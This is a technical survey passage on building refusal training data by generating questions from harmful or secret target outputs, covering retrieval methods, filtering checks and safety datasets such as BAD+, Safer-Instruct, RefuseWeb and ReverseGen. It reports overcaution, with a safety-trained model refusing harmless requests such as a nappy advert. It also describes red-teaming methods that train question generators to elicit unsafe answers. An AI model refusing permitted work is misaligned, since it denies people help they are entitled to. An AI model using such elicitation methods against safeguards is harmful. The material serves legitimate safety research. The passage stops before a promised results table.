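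Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *CoverSynth*, had a different purpose. They generated questions to test search systems, so a missing kind of question could hide a failure, much as it could in refusal data. They define coverage along several lines at once: which clusters of concepts the questions reach, which documents, which types of user would ask them, and what sort of work the answer requires. For the last of these they list eight intents, such as looking up a fact, comparing two things or finding the cause of a problem. They also record whether the answer draws on several files and whether it takes several steps. To measure how evenly the questions spread over the combinations, they use

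AD = −Σ p(ω) log p(ω) / log |Ω|

where Ω is the set of possible combinations and p(ω) is the share of questions in combination ω. A value of 1 means that every combination has equally many questions, and 0 means that all the questions are of one sort. CoverSynth's sets scored between 0.77 and 0.91, and the sets they compared it with scored between 0.35 and 0.70.

The next table compares coverage of the five collections. A document counts as well covered if it belongs to at least one cluster with five or more questions. Another automatic method generated the reference questions for the legal files and the regulations, and the other three collections came with their own.

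| Collection | Clusters with no question: reference | Clusters with no question: CoverSynth | Documents well covered: reference | Documents well covered: CoverSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company wiki | 54% | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| Legal files | 59% | 0% | 99% | 76% |
| Technical support notes | 31% | 18% | 54% | 87% |
| Regulations | 44% | 0% | 28% | 100% |
| Company policies | 57% | 2% | 67% | 98% |

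For the company policies, CoverSynth's set had wider coverage than the human set despite having fewer questions (147 against 685). For the company wiki, the comparison is less impressive because CoverSynth's set had more questions (150 against 53). For the legal files, CoverSynth's questions covered every cluster, but fewer clusters had multiple questions.

The zeros are also easier to achieve than they look, because a question counts towards every cluster that its source document belongs to, and most documents belong to several. A question about a single paragraph can therefore count as covering clusters that the question has nothing to do with.

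The wider question sets exposed more failures. On the company policies, all twelve search systems found every document they needed for 91% of the human-written questions, but for only 12% of CoverSynth's. Some of this gap is probably due to CoverSynth's deliberately harder questions, such as ones that need several steps, rather than their wider coverage.

### What is a repeated word worth?

Whether repetition is a waste depends on what the questions are for. In doc2query, the copied words helped because BM25 counts how often a word appears. Many shopping sites use Boolean matching, which checks only whether a product title contains a word, so a second copy has no effect.

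In *SAM-D2Q*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a query generator for this setting at the online shop AliExpress. They first trained it only on pairs where the customer's query had at least one word that the product's text lacked, so that it would learn to add words rather than copy them. Later training rewarded relevance, visual details from the product's photo such as colour and sleeve length, and words with high sales potential.

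On a test index of 8.8 million products, the expanded titles raised the average number of relevant products among the top 3,000 results from 454.5 to 594.1, compared with 558.0 for a text-only doc2query model. These results don't isolate the effect of requiring new words, because the full system also used the photos and the extra rewards. The argument about repeated words follows from how Boolean matching works, so it doesn't depend on the experiment.

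Each copy of an example adds to the loss that refusal training minimises, so repetition matters, much as it does in BM25. It would have no effect in a list of blocked phrases, which would work like Boolean matching. If the publisher's dataset has a thousand wordings of "How does the novel end?" and one request for a review, the direct question gets 99.9% of the weight, which concentrates training on a question that the assistant would probably refuse anyway.

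### Popular queries and rare ones

A search engine's score is an average over test queries. When those queries come from real users, common needs count for more than rare ones, so the score behaves like mass coverage. In the earlier novel example, requests for reviews made up 2% of the forbidden questions. A search engine that failed on all of those requests but was perfect on everything else would still score 0.98 out of 1. An assistant with the same record would reveal the ending to anybody who asked for a review, and the first reader to notice could tell everyone else.

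Zhou and colleagues go further and build popularity into the generator. They reward a new word according to its estimated value in a product category:

value = search traffic × rate at which searches lead to a purchase

Smoothing adjusts the estimate for words with little data, but a word that few people search for still gets a low reward. This is sensible for a shop. The paper's example of a weak query is "chic dress", which is accurate but less valuable than "casual dress". For refusal data, the same reward would teach the generator to avoid the rare questions that a developer is most likely to have missed.

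Training on real queries also has a subtler problem. Nogueira notes that people learn what a search engine can't answer and stop asking it. Query logs therefore leave out questions that users would ask if they expected a good answer. The logs of a chatbot that refuses certain questions could have a similar gap, and a generator trained to imitate those logs would miss the same questions.

Artificial queries don't necessarily fill it, and they may be a poor guide to ordinary traffic too. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (Sinha, Mall and Roy, 2024) measured how often each document in three collections came up in search results, first with artificial queries and then with millions of real ones from the AOL search engine. The two measurements had little or no correlation. On a collection of news articles, the real queries produced a much more unequal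 spread. Their Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for total inequality, was 0.60, compared with 0.31 to 0.46 for the artificial queries.

One of the methods produced 84.9 million queries for Wikipedia, but generating that many didn't make them realistic. The artificial queries were combinations of words selected by simple rules, and a modern language model that has seen examples of real queries should produce more realistic ones. For refusals, questions that differ somewhat from normal traffic could even be useful, provided that people might actually ask them. The comparison mainly shows that a developer can't estimate mass coverage from generated questions alone and needs some record of what users send.

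Steering is the more promising idea to borrow, but most of these methods take their list of question types from the text. Doc2Query++ clusters a document's sentences and gives the document one topic per cluster. The target output "the niece forged the will" is a single sentence, so it has at most one topic, and the first question about the forgery would bring topic recall to 100%. Starting from the whole last chapter would produce more topics, including the handwriting that the solicitor recognises, but it would also produce questions about harmless parts of the chapter, which the assistant should answer.

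CoverSynth's list transfers better because parts of it describe the person asking and the work the answer requires. Its user types could separate an ordinary reader from a journalist or an editor. But a dataset could score a perfect 1 for its spread over the eight intents without containing a question in Spanish, because the score doesn't measure language. A request to write a review also doesn't fit any of the eight intents well. Someone would have to think of both and add them to the list before a generator could detect that they were missing.

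## How can a generated question be checked against its answer?

Pushing a generator towards unusual questions makes it more likely that some won't fit the answer they came from. The developer then needs a check that removes those questions but keeps the unusual ones that fit. One possible check, from research on search, is query likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to a query given a text.

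Ponte and Croft (1998), in *A Language Modeling Approach to Information Retrieval*, proposed ranking documents by how likely each one would be to generate the user's query. They reasoned that people have some idea of the words a useful document will contain, and choose words that set it apart from other documents. The simplest version treats the words as independent and multiplies their probabilities:

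p(q|d) = ∏ p(w|d), over every word w in the query q

Here p(w|d) is the share of the words in document d that are w. A document that lacks just one word of the query scores zero, however well it matches the rest. To avoid this, Ponte and Croft gave a missing word the probability it has in the whole collection. For words that occur in the document, they blended the word's share there with its average share across all documents containing it, because a single document is a small sample.

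Researchers call this kind of adjustment smoothing. Roth (2009), in *Assessing Wikipedia-Based Cross-Language Retrieval Models*, describes a common form, which mixes the document's figures with those of a large collection:

p(w|d) = (1 − λ) × share of w in the document + λ × share of w in the collection

Suppose someone at the publisher searches the catalogue for "solicitor penmanship". The novel's last chapter has 2,000 words, of which 20 are "solicitor", but it uses "handwriting" and never "penmanship". In the catalogue as a whole, one word in 10,000 is "solicitor" and one in a million is "penmanship". Without smoothing, the chapter scores zero, the same as a text that contains neither word. With λ = 0.1, it scores about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, 900 times the score of such a text.

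Ponte and Croft compared their full method with standard word weighting on two sets of about 50 queries each. Their method raised average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked near the top, from 0.187 to 0.223 on one set and from 0.229 to 0.249 on the other.

### Language models as scorers

Word counts miss synonyms and word order. Sachan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation*, replaced them with an existing language model. They took the 1,000 passages that a search engine ranked highest and showed the model each passage z, followed by an instruction to write a question based on it. The model didn't actually write one. They read off the probability it gave to each token of the user's real question, and averaged the logarithms:

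score = (1/|q|) Σ log p(qₜ | earlier tokens of q, z)

where |q| is the number of tokens in the question. Starting from BM25 results, this raised the share of questions with a correct answer somewhere in the top 20 passages from 68.2% to 79.5%, averaged over four datasets. The model had no training on pairs of questions and passages.

*Questions Are All You Need to Train a Dense Passage Retriever* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, used these scores to train a dense retriever, a search model that compares embeddings of queries and documents. In *Unleashing the Power of LLMs in Dense Retrieval with Query Likelihood Modeling* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues instead used query likelihood to prepare a model for retrieval training. The model first learned to predict queries from documents with 60% of the tokens hidden, using only the information stored at the document's final token. It then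 learned to give matching queries and documents similar embeddings. Its reciprocal rank at 10 on MS MARCO was 0.424, slightly above the best rival's 0.419.

A side experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more useful for checking questions. They re-ranked BM25 results, which had scored 0.187, by query likelihood. Llama-2-7B lowered the score to 0.021 without training for the task, but raised it to 0.287 after being trained to predict queries. Sachan and colleagues got improvements from several models without such training, so the prompt or set-up may partly explain the drop. A developer should test a likelihood scorer on pairs that are known to fit before trusting it with new ones.

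### When the answer is fixed and the questions vary

A search engine compares many documents for one query. By Bayes' rule,

p(d|q) = p(q|d) p(d) / p(q)

and p(q) is the same for every document, so it drops out of the ranking. Sachan and colleagues also assume that p(d) is the same for every passage, which leaves only p(q|d).

A developer checking generated questions has the opposite task, comparing many questions x for one target output y. The quantity of interest is how strongly each question leads to the output:

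p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

This time p(y) is constant but p(x) varies. Ranking by the likelihood p(x|y) alone leaves out the division by p(x), so questions that are common regardless of the answer rank highest. The next table shows the difference for "the niece forged the will", with invented probabilities.

| Question | Probability given the answer | Probability on its own | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
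| "What happens at the end?" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| "Who forged the will?" | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

The generic question scores 20 times higher than the question about the forger on likelihood, but after the division the question about the forger scores 500 times higher. The result of the division is how many times more probable the question makes the answer, and its logarithm is called pointwise mutual information.

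Length causes a similar problem. Dividing by |q| doesn't affect a ranking of passages, since they all share one query. But generated questions differ in length, so summing their log-probabilities without dividing by |q| would favour short ones.

For a fixed output, ranking questions by the ratio is the same as ranking them by p(y|x), and in the *BayesPrompt* experiment, searching for the highest p(y|x) produced near-gibberish. Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable, and dividing by them magnifies the error. It is therefore safer to use the ratio to score questions that a generator has already written in normal language than to search for questions that maximise it.

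It also gives low scores to broad questions that belong in the data. "What happens at the end?" has a ratio of only 2, but the assistant still has to refuse it. A cut-off of 10 would remove it and probably the request for a review. A cut-off just above 1 would keep both but might let in "What is a will?", because a reverse model can give a question a high probability just because it shares a subject with the answer.

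### Does the direction of scoring matter?

Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared scoring a query given a document with scoring the document given the query. They used an ordinary model and one trained on text in reverse order. They tested both on NF-Corpus, which pairs 323 queries in simple English with about 3,600 medical documents, and on MS MARCO, where each question came with ten passages. The table gives nDCG@10 out of 100.

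| Model | What it scored | NF-Corpus | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Document given query | 3.89 | 53.00 |
| Reverse-trained | Document given query | 3.95 | 52.07 |
| Ordinary | Query given document | 48.08 | 54.46 |
| Reverse-trained | Query given document | 43.23 | 61.49 |

On NF-Corpus, almost all of the difference came from the direction of scoring, and reverse training made the result slightly worse. On MS MARCO, changing the scoring direction improved the ordinary model by only 1.5 points, and most of the improvement to 61.49 came from using the reverse-trained model.

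Yerram and colleagues attribute the NF-Corpus result to the mismatch between the texts. A short, simple query does little to help a model predict a long document full of medical terms, but the document helps a great deal in predicting the query. They found the same pattern when matching summary sentences to the parts of a news article that support them. Scoring the summary given the article achieved 53.2 on a measure of similarity, compared with 9.3 for the opposite direction. Yin and colleagues argue similarly from their entropy formula that the more concentrated reverse probabilities should make it easier to tell good answers from bad.

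Bayes' rule suggests another reason. The probability of a document given a query depends heavily on how predictable the document is in the first place, so plain documents can outrank relevant ones. Scoring the query given the document removes that effect, because

p(q|d) / p(q) = p(d|q) / p(d)

When p(q) is constant, ordinary query likelihood already ranks documents by the ratio, which divides out each document's own probability. When ranking questions, a developer has to divide by each question's own probability explicitly.

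All of these experiments ranked long texts against a fixed short one. In a further test, the reverse-trained model picked the best of 16 chatbot answers to each question. After a correction for length, its choices won 32.4% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers, while answers picked using the chatbot's own probabilities won 27.1%. None of the tests ranked questions for a fixed answer, so they support the general approach but don't measure how well the ratio works for refusal data.

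### Answering the question again

A round-trip check gives the generated question to a model that answers it, and tests whether the original answer comes back. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, used the method to make training data for systems that find answers in a passage. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) sets it out in three steps:

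1. Choose an answer, a, from the passage.
2. Generate a question from the answer and the passage.
3. Have a model answer the question from the passage, without showing it a. Keep the question if the new answer matches a.

Training on the questions that passed improved Alberti and colleagues' results on two standard benchmarks.

Developers have chosen different models to answer the generated questions. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 answered the questions it had written. This is convenient, but a model that misreads a passage while writing a question may misread it the same way while answering. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends a checker different from the model in training, and preferably stronger. This advice matters more for refusals, because the model in training is the one learning to refuse.

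Search researchers have a version of this check that doesn't need a written answer. According to *It's All Relative!* (2023), the developers of Promptagator used a search model to check each generated query against its source document, and found this filter important for quality. *It's All Relative!* replaces the search model with a language model. The prompt contains examples of relevant and irrelevant query-document pairs, and the filter compares the probabilities the model gives to the two labels. This is a separate relevance model, like the filter in Doc2Query--, but it needs only a few examples instead of a large training set.

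### What each check wrongly throws away

Checking a question by its likelihood takes the least extra compute, because the generator has already calculated it. This check is also the most likely to remove rare questions, because the likelihood isn't divided by p(x), the probability of the question itself.

*PaRaDe* (Drozdov, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) picks example pairs of queries and documents for a prompt by choosing those in which the query is least likely given the document. In a test with 100 candidate examples, the least likely one gave an nDCG@10 of 64.1, compared with an average of 62.8. But across nine datasets, the method beat the average of ten random examples on only four.

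The low-likelihood pairs also included mistakes. Drozdov and colleagues checked them by hand to remove wrong labels and duplicates. They skipped none on MS MARCO but 17 on a fact-checking dataset, where shortening long examples had sometimes cut out necessary information. Unusual questions and bad ones can therefore both have low likelihoods, so it makes sense for a person to read a sample before a filter deletes them all.

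A separate relevance model usually measures fit more accurately. Sachan and colleagues compared their likelihood method with T5 models trained on relevance labels from MS MARCO, using a different set of questions. With BM25 alone, the first passage contained the answer for 22.3% of questions. Likelihood scoring raised this to 36.1%, and the largest relevance model raised it to 44.2%. A relevance model with 250 million parameters reached 39.1%, more than the likelihood scorer with 3 billion. The gap almost disappeared when they counted an answer anywhere in the top 100 passages.

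A relevance model may reject good questions that don't resemble the matches it was trained on. The Doc2Query-- filter seems to have discarded useful variety on subjects far from its training data. Refusal data is also difficult because relevance models judge whether a text answers a question. "The niece forged the will" doesn't answer "Whose handwriting does the solicitor recognise on the will?" or a request for a review. The publisher needs to know whether a good response would give away the forgery. A language model could judge that if it were asked to do so, shown examples that included some indirect questions, and given the manuscript to consult.

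Round-trip checks come closest to testing a question against its answer directly, but they are strict. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* notes that round-trip filtering improves precision (the share of kept questions that are good) but may reduce recall (the share of good questions that are kept). If the check requires an exact match, the yes/no question and the request for a review both fail, because neither reply would match the target sentence. A judge that checks whether the response conveys the secret would pass both.

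A single attempt can also reject a good question by chance. In the earlier example, a model asked "How does the novel end?" revealed the forgery 30% of the time, so one attempt would discard the question 70% of the time. Making five attempts and keeping the question if any of them succeeds would keep it 83% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. However, extra attempts take more computing and give a poor question more chances to pass by luck.

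A round trip breaks down completely if the answering model refuses. Let f be the chance that an answer to the question would convey the target output, and r the chance that the model refuses to answer. The question then passes with probability

f × (1 − r)

The check can give an excellent question and a useless one the same result. "Who forged the will?" might have f = 0.95, but if the assistant always refuses it, r = 1 and the result is zero. "What is a will?" is always answered, but its result is also zero because f = 0. If the assistant refuses only some of the good questions, those that pass the check will mostly be ones it currently fails to refuse. They may be valuable for training, but they don't show how well the refused questions fit.

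The publisher can avoid this by running the check on a private copy of the assistant that has the manuscript and no instruction to keep the ending secret. If the outputs were dangerous, this copy would have to write a harmful answer for every question it checked. Scoring by likelihood or relevance doesn't require that, since the model only reads the question and the target output. A relevance model asked for a written verdict might still refuse. Comparing the probabilities of two fixed labels, as in *It's All Relative!*, doesn't depend on a written reply, though refusal training could distort the probabilities.

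## How have safety datasets been built from harmful outputs?

Three research projects have generated questions by treating harmful outputs as the answers. One started from chatbots' unsafe replies, one from collections of harmful posts and one from web pages. They also differed in how they filtered the questions and in what they taught the model to answer.

### Starting from a chatbot's unsafe replies

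In *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) worked with small chit-chat models from before ChatGPT. They began with 38,472 user messages from BAD (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue), a dataset in which crowdworkers had tried to get chatbots to produce toxic or biased replies. To measure how often each message led to an unsafe reply, they had three chatbots answer every message ten times and counted a reply as safe only if two automatic classifiers both rated it safe.

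For 14,302 of the messages, all three chatbots gave unsafe replies at least half the time. These became the seed questions, meaning known questions that supply the outputs from which a generator writes new ones. The first round went as follows:

1. Fine-tune one of the chatbots, DialoGPT, to write the user's message when given the reply.
2. For each seed question, pick one reply at random from each of the three chatbots, which gives 42,906 replies.
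3. Generate a new message from each reply.
4. Keep the message if all three chatbots give unsafe replies to it at least half the time. This left 22,069.

The reverse model minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | y, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where y is the reply, x is the message and N is the number of tokens in the message. It is the usual loss for training a chatbot, with the message and the reply swapped.

The filter in the last step is a loose round-trip check. A message passes if it leads to any unsafe reply, even one unlike the reply it was generated from. This makes sense for safety data, since a question that leads to a different harm probably still needs a refusal. But like other round-trip checks, the filter is of little use with a model that already refuses most of the questions.

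The first round produced very uneven data, with medical messages making up only 0.4% of the total. Starting only from replies to medical messages raised the medical share from 0.3% to 5%, and adding the category's name after the reply raised it to 19%. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of steering to build BAD+, which has 122,692 messages and more than 3,000 in each of 12 categories. Random samples from BAD+ had as much variety in their four-word sequences as the seed questions did.

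They also tested the ratio from the previous section, p(x|y)/p(x), by using it to adjust the generator's choice of each word. The share of unsafe replies to the generated messages rose from 63% to 73%, and fluency fell slightly. This supports dividing by a question's own probability when the answer is fixed, although the measurement counted any unsafe reply, not just the original one. A similar adjustment to steer the generator away from openly toxic wording cut the messages' average toxicity score from 0.44 to 0.24, but the share of unsafe replies barely changed, at 62%. Polite wording evidently did little to make these messages safer to answer, so a refusal dataset needs politely worded examples.

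For the training data, Zhang and colleagues paired each message with a reply that changes the subject, such as an offer to talk about Hollywood, and fine-tuned DialoGPT on these pairs along with some ordinary conversation. With equal amounts of data, BAD+ reduced unsafe replies more than BAD did, and the difference was largest in the five categories that BAD covered least. Adding more BAD+ data reduced unsafe replies further.

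The choice of training messages also mattered. On a test set split evenly between messages that often led to unsafe replies and messages that seldom did, 47.5% of the untrained model's replies were unsafe. Training on the first kind of message reduced this to 17.4%, and training on the second kind reduced it to 20.7%. But the same classifiers chose the data and scored the results, and their safety judgements were right for only 86 of 100 replies checked by hand.

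### Starting from harmful posts

Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, used harmful text that people had already written. They trained a reverse model by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Their method is close to instruction backtranslation, except that they then gave the model texts a chatbot should never produce. These texts came from existing research datasets, Reddit and Twitter, and covered hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and illegal activities.

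Shi and colleagues kept only the generated instructions that GPT-4 judged unsafe to answer. For one version of the dataset, GPT-4 also wrote new responses and then checked them. A second version used the same one-sentence apology as the response to every instruction.

| Category | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5,004 | 3,274 | 65% |
| Illegal activities | 4,198 | 2,384 | 57% |
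| Sexual content | 4,411 | 2,149 | 49% |
| Self-harm | 8,604 | 2,447 | 28% |

The low figure for self-harm is probably due to the source texts. Many were posts by people describing their own distress, and a harmless question, such as how someone has been feeling, could lead to a post like that even though the post belongs to a harmful category.

GPT-4 judged each instruction without checking whether it fitted the post it came from. This is reasonable, because refusal data only has to show whether the model should refuse the instruction. But the filter applies GPT-4's standard of what is unsafe instead of the developer's policy. With this filter, the publisher in the earlier example would lose "How does the novel end?", because the question is harmless when asked about almost any other book.

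Shi and colleagues didn't discard the harmful text after generating the instruction. They made it the rejected half of a preference pair, with the new safe response as the preferred half. After some ordinary fine-tuning, they trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β log [p(r|x) / p₀(r|x)] − β log [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)] )

Here x is the instruction, r is the safe response and y is the original harmful text. The model being trained is p, and p₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps p close to p₀. The loss falls as p makes the safe response more likely, and the harmful text less likely, than p₀ does.

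The harmful text therefore contributes something to training, though how much probably depends on how well it matches the instruction. If the model would never have answered the instruction with anything like that post, making the post even less likely teaches it very little.

The finished dataset has 10,254 pairs. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 96% were valid in every part. The researchers trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 4,500 of the pairs and 4,500 ordinary helpful examples, since safety data alone would have made it refuse too much. The next table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged safe on three sets of 300 prompts. HH and BeaverTails are safety datasets from other research groups.

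| Model | HH | BeaverTails | Safer-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 48.0 | 53.0 | 17.7 |
| Alpaca trained on 9,000 examples from HH | 86.0 | 81.7 | 47.7 |
| Alpaca trained on Safer-Instruct, GPT-4's responses | 94.7 | 90.0 | 73.0 |
| Alpaca trained on Safer-Instruct, fixed apology | 94.7 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4 | 99.3 | 100 | 59.7 |

The test in the last column favors the models trained on Safer-Instruct, because the same pipeline produced both the test and their training data. On the other two tests, which are a fairer comparison, models trained on the generated data still did better than those trained on the same amount of human-annotated data.

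GPT-4's score in the last column is surprisingly low. It had flagged these instructions as unsafe, yet about 40% of its answers to them were unsafe. Shi and colleagues suggest that some of this unsafe behavior carried over into the responses it wrote for the dataset, which would explain why the fixed apology worked better.

Neither version made Alpaca worse at ordinary conversation. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of general questions marked out of 10, rose from 4.43 to 4.78 with GPT-4's responses and to 4.63 with the apology. But MT-Bench doesn't test whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects, where a fixed apology is most likely to cause trouble. Shi and colleagues also warn that the generated instructions may lean towards those that were common in the ChatGPT conversations, which would be another effect of the reverse model's prior.

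### Starting from web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) moved refusal examples into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from general text. To build their dataset, RefuseWeb, they used two classifiers to score pages from a large web dataset for harmfulness from 0 to 5, taking the higher score to avoid missing harmful pages. A language model then turned each page that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines, explains why and, where suitable, offers an alternative. To vary the dialogues, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher.

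The request and the refusal are written together, so there is no separate reverse model. The link between output and question is also looser than in the other two projects. The page may supply only a subject, since the dialogue can be useful even if the page would answer the request poorly. The paper's main text does not give the size of RefuseWeb or describe any filter for the finished dialogues.

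Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of data, then gave them all the same kind of instruction training, including standard safety examples. After this, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The models diverged after further fine-tuning on school maths problems, which can make a model refuse less often even though the problems are harmless. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the maths training.

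| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With safer rewrites of harmful pages added | 33.6% |
| With RefuseWeb added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts added as well | 20.0% |

RefuseWeb accounts for a drop of 8.5 percentage points. The paper's main result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, is for the whole recipe, which also puts warning tags in harmful text. Maini and colleagues added the datasets in only one order, so the experiment doesn't show what RefuseWeb would do alone. It may also have contributed to the result in the last row, because a language model wrote the moral education texts from RefuseWeb's dialogues.

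The evidence on over-refusal conflicts. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests on controversial subjects and found no increase in refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the finished model, SafeLM, on 300 everyday requests and judged 88.7% of its responses helpful, compared with 93.7% for a standard model of the same size. SafeLM refused to write an advertisement for nappies and to plan a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style. It also scored 13% on a test of following instructions precisely, against 27% for the standard model. The two models had different instruction training, which could explain some of the gap. Both studies tested the whole training recipe, so it is unclear whether RefuseWeb contributes to over-refusal.

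Few projects from 2026 generate questions from harmful outputs to build refusal data, though researchers still use harmful web pages in other ways. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier from the SafeLM project to find harmful pages, then inserted short first-person comments in which an assistant reflects on what it has just read. Its safety prompts for later training came from existing datasets. Li, Tang and colleagues inserted labels that mark each passage as safe or unsafe. Researchers have also generated questions from harmful outputs to test models that have already had safety training, as in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024).

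### Learning from failures without an answer

*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents ReverseGen, which trains a proposer model to write questions that make a particular target model fail. Despite its name, ReverseGen never generates a question from an answer. The proposer first learns to imitate a small set of harmful requests, then writes new ones. The target model answers them, and a classifier decides which answers are unsafe. DPO trains the proposer to prefer questions that led to unsafe answers over questions that didn't, and the cycle repeats. The loss has the same form as in Safer-Instruct, but compares two questions instead of two responses.

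Before any training on failures, about 5% of the questions from a 7-billion-parameter proposer got an unsafe answer from Vicuna, a chatbot of similar size. After three rounds of this training, 88% did. For Llama-2-7b-chat, which had stronger safety training, the figure rose only from 0.5% to 8.5%. The proposer's questions for Llama became less like one another but more like those from earlier in training, as measured by a novelty score that fell from 35.4 to 2.4.

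Li, Gao and colleagues made Vicuna safer by having it answer the generated questions with an added reminder to respond safely, then fine-tuning it on those answers without the reminder. With questions from a smaller proposer trained on failures, Vicuna's average rate of unsafe answers on three test sets fell from 10.9% to 0.8%. Questions from a proposer that had never trained on failures reduced the rate to 2.2%, so most of the benefit came from adding harmful questions with safe answers. Training the proposer on failures helped on the two test sets that differed from the starting requests, but led to slightly more unsafe answers on the set that resembled them (2.2% against 1.4%).

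ReverseGen can find questions about a harm that nobody has listed, as long as the classifier detects the harm in the answer. In the novel example, a proposer might happen to ask whether the detective keeps her job, a question that the sentence about the niece would rarely produce. A judge given the manuscript and the rule that nothing from the last chapter may be revealed would mark the assistant's answer as a failure. The proposer would then learn to ask more questions like that one.

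But ReverseGen learns to avoid questions that the target model already refuses. If the assistant always refuses "Who forged the will?", the proposer gets no reward for generating it. Unrelated training could still remove that refusal later, as the maths experiment suggests, and the dataset would then have few examples to restore it. Generating from a target output produces the question whether or not the assistant already refuses it, and the data can be reused for another model.

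Giving the generator a target output can also move it directly to a new subject. Zhang and colleagues trained two generators only on messages that attack someone's identity. One wrote messages from replies, and the other wrote them without replies. Given replies from other categories, the first produced messages in more categories than the second. In another comparison, they listed the 100 noun phrases in each set of messages that were most strongly associated with unsafe replies. For reverse generation, 53 of the phrases were absent from the original dataset's list, compared with 16 for the generator without replies. The generator without replies wasn't trained on failures, so the result doesn't show that reverse generation would beat ReverseGen.

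### The collection of outputs sets the ceiling

All three answer-conditioned projects depend on the outputs they start from. If Y is the collection of outputs and K is the number of kinds of question the policy forbids, then

type coverage ≤ (forbidden kinds that lead to an output in Y) / K

Generating more questions from the same outputs can bring coverage up to this limit, but raising the limit takes new outputs.

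Suppose the publisher's novel has 12 secrets, and four kinds of question lead to each secret alone. Two more kinds, requests for a review and open questions about the ending, lead to all 12, which makes 50 kinds in total. If the publisher lists only nine of the secrets, the generator can cover at most 9 × 4 + 2 = 38 kinds, or 76%, however many questions it writes. It can still cover the two broad kinds, because any one secret is enough to produce them, but it will miss the specific questions about the three forgotten secrets unless it happens to produce some that are off its subject.

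Medical messages stayed rare in BAD+ until Zhang and colleagues started from medical replies, which shows how strongly the outputs shape the questions. BAD+ is more than eight times the size of its seed set, but all of its messages fall into the same 12 categories. Safer-Instruct is similarly limited because its four categories of source text leave out topics such as malware and invasions of privacy. Any questions about those would have to come from stray posts in the four categories.

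RefuseWeb draws on a much wider range of text, and its requests cover fraud, hacking, disinformation, privacy violations and several other harms. But a page can contribute only if someone has published it and the classifiers score it highly. No web page reveals the ending of an unreleased novel, and a classifier trained to find violence and abuse would give such a page a low score.

Some harmful outputs may not exist in any document, because a model can put them together from harmless documents. Li, Tang and colleagues demonstrated this in a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. The policy let the model say what a drug does, including any harm, but not name a drug that would cause a given harm. The researchers removed every forbidden statement from the training text. When they supplied the opening of the model's reply, the model still gave the forbidden answer to 30.6% of harmful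 requests by inferring it from the permitted statements. A collection of documents would miss outputs like these, but replies sampled from a model, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, could include some of them.

The main alternative is to start from a written list of harms. Shi and colleagues argue against this, saying that lists and hand-written scenarios are narrow and reflect their writers' biases, while real examples give a broader range. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) uses a detailed list of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories to organise training data for a classifier that checks chatbots' responses. The prompts came first, and several language models then wrote 478,532 responses to them.

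A list that long can still leave out a harm, but it makes gaps in the data easier to find, because a developer can count the examples under each subcategory and see which have none. A collection of harmful posts alone doesn't show which harms are absent. Developers can also combine the two approaches by using the list to decide which outputs to collect or write, then generating questions from those outputs. The publisher would do this by going through the last chapter scene by scene and writing down what each scene reveals, and someone would then notice that the detective's resignation was missing.

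## Does the method find gaps in refusal training, and does filling them help?

A model can refuse a kind of question that its training data lacks, since refusal training often generalises. The gaps that matter most are questions the model answers when it should refuse, and finding them requires testing the model on them. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with questions generated from harmful answers, a method they call response-guided question augmentation.

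They took 100 seed questions from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests in ten categories. For each seed question, a model without safety training wrote 100 answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote questions that would lead to those answers, until there were about 1,000 different questions. GPT-4o also wrote about 1,000 paraphrases of each seed question, to test what generating questions from answers adds. Six models then answered all the questions, and a judge model marked each answer safe or unsafe.

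The 100 answers to a seed question included only about 26 distinct ones on average. The standard deviation was 21, so some seed questions must have had far fewer. Addepalli and colleagues reused the answers to reach 1,000 questions, or nearly 40 for each distinct answer. Because the answers limit the kinds of question a generator can produce, more varied answers might have added more than the extra questions did.

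The next table gives the results. Its "seeds" columns show how many of the 100 seed questions led to at least one unsafe answer.

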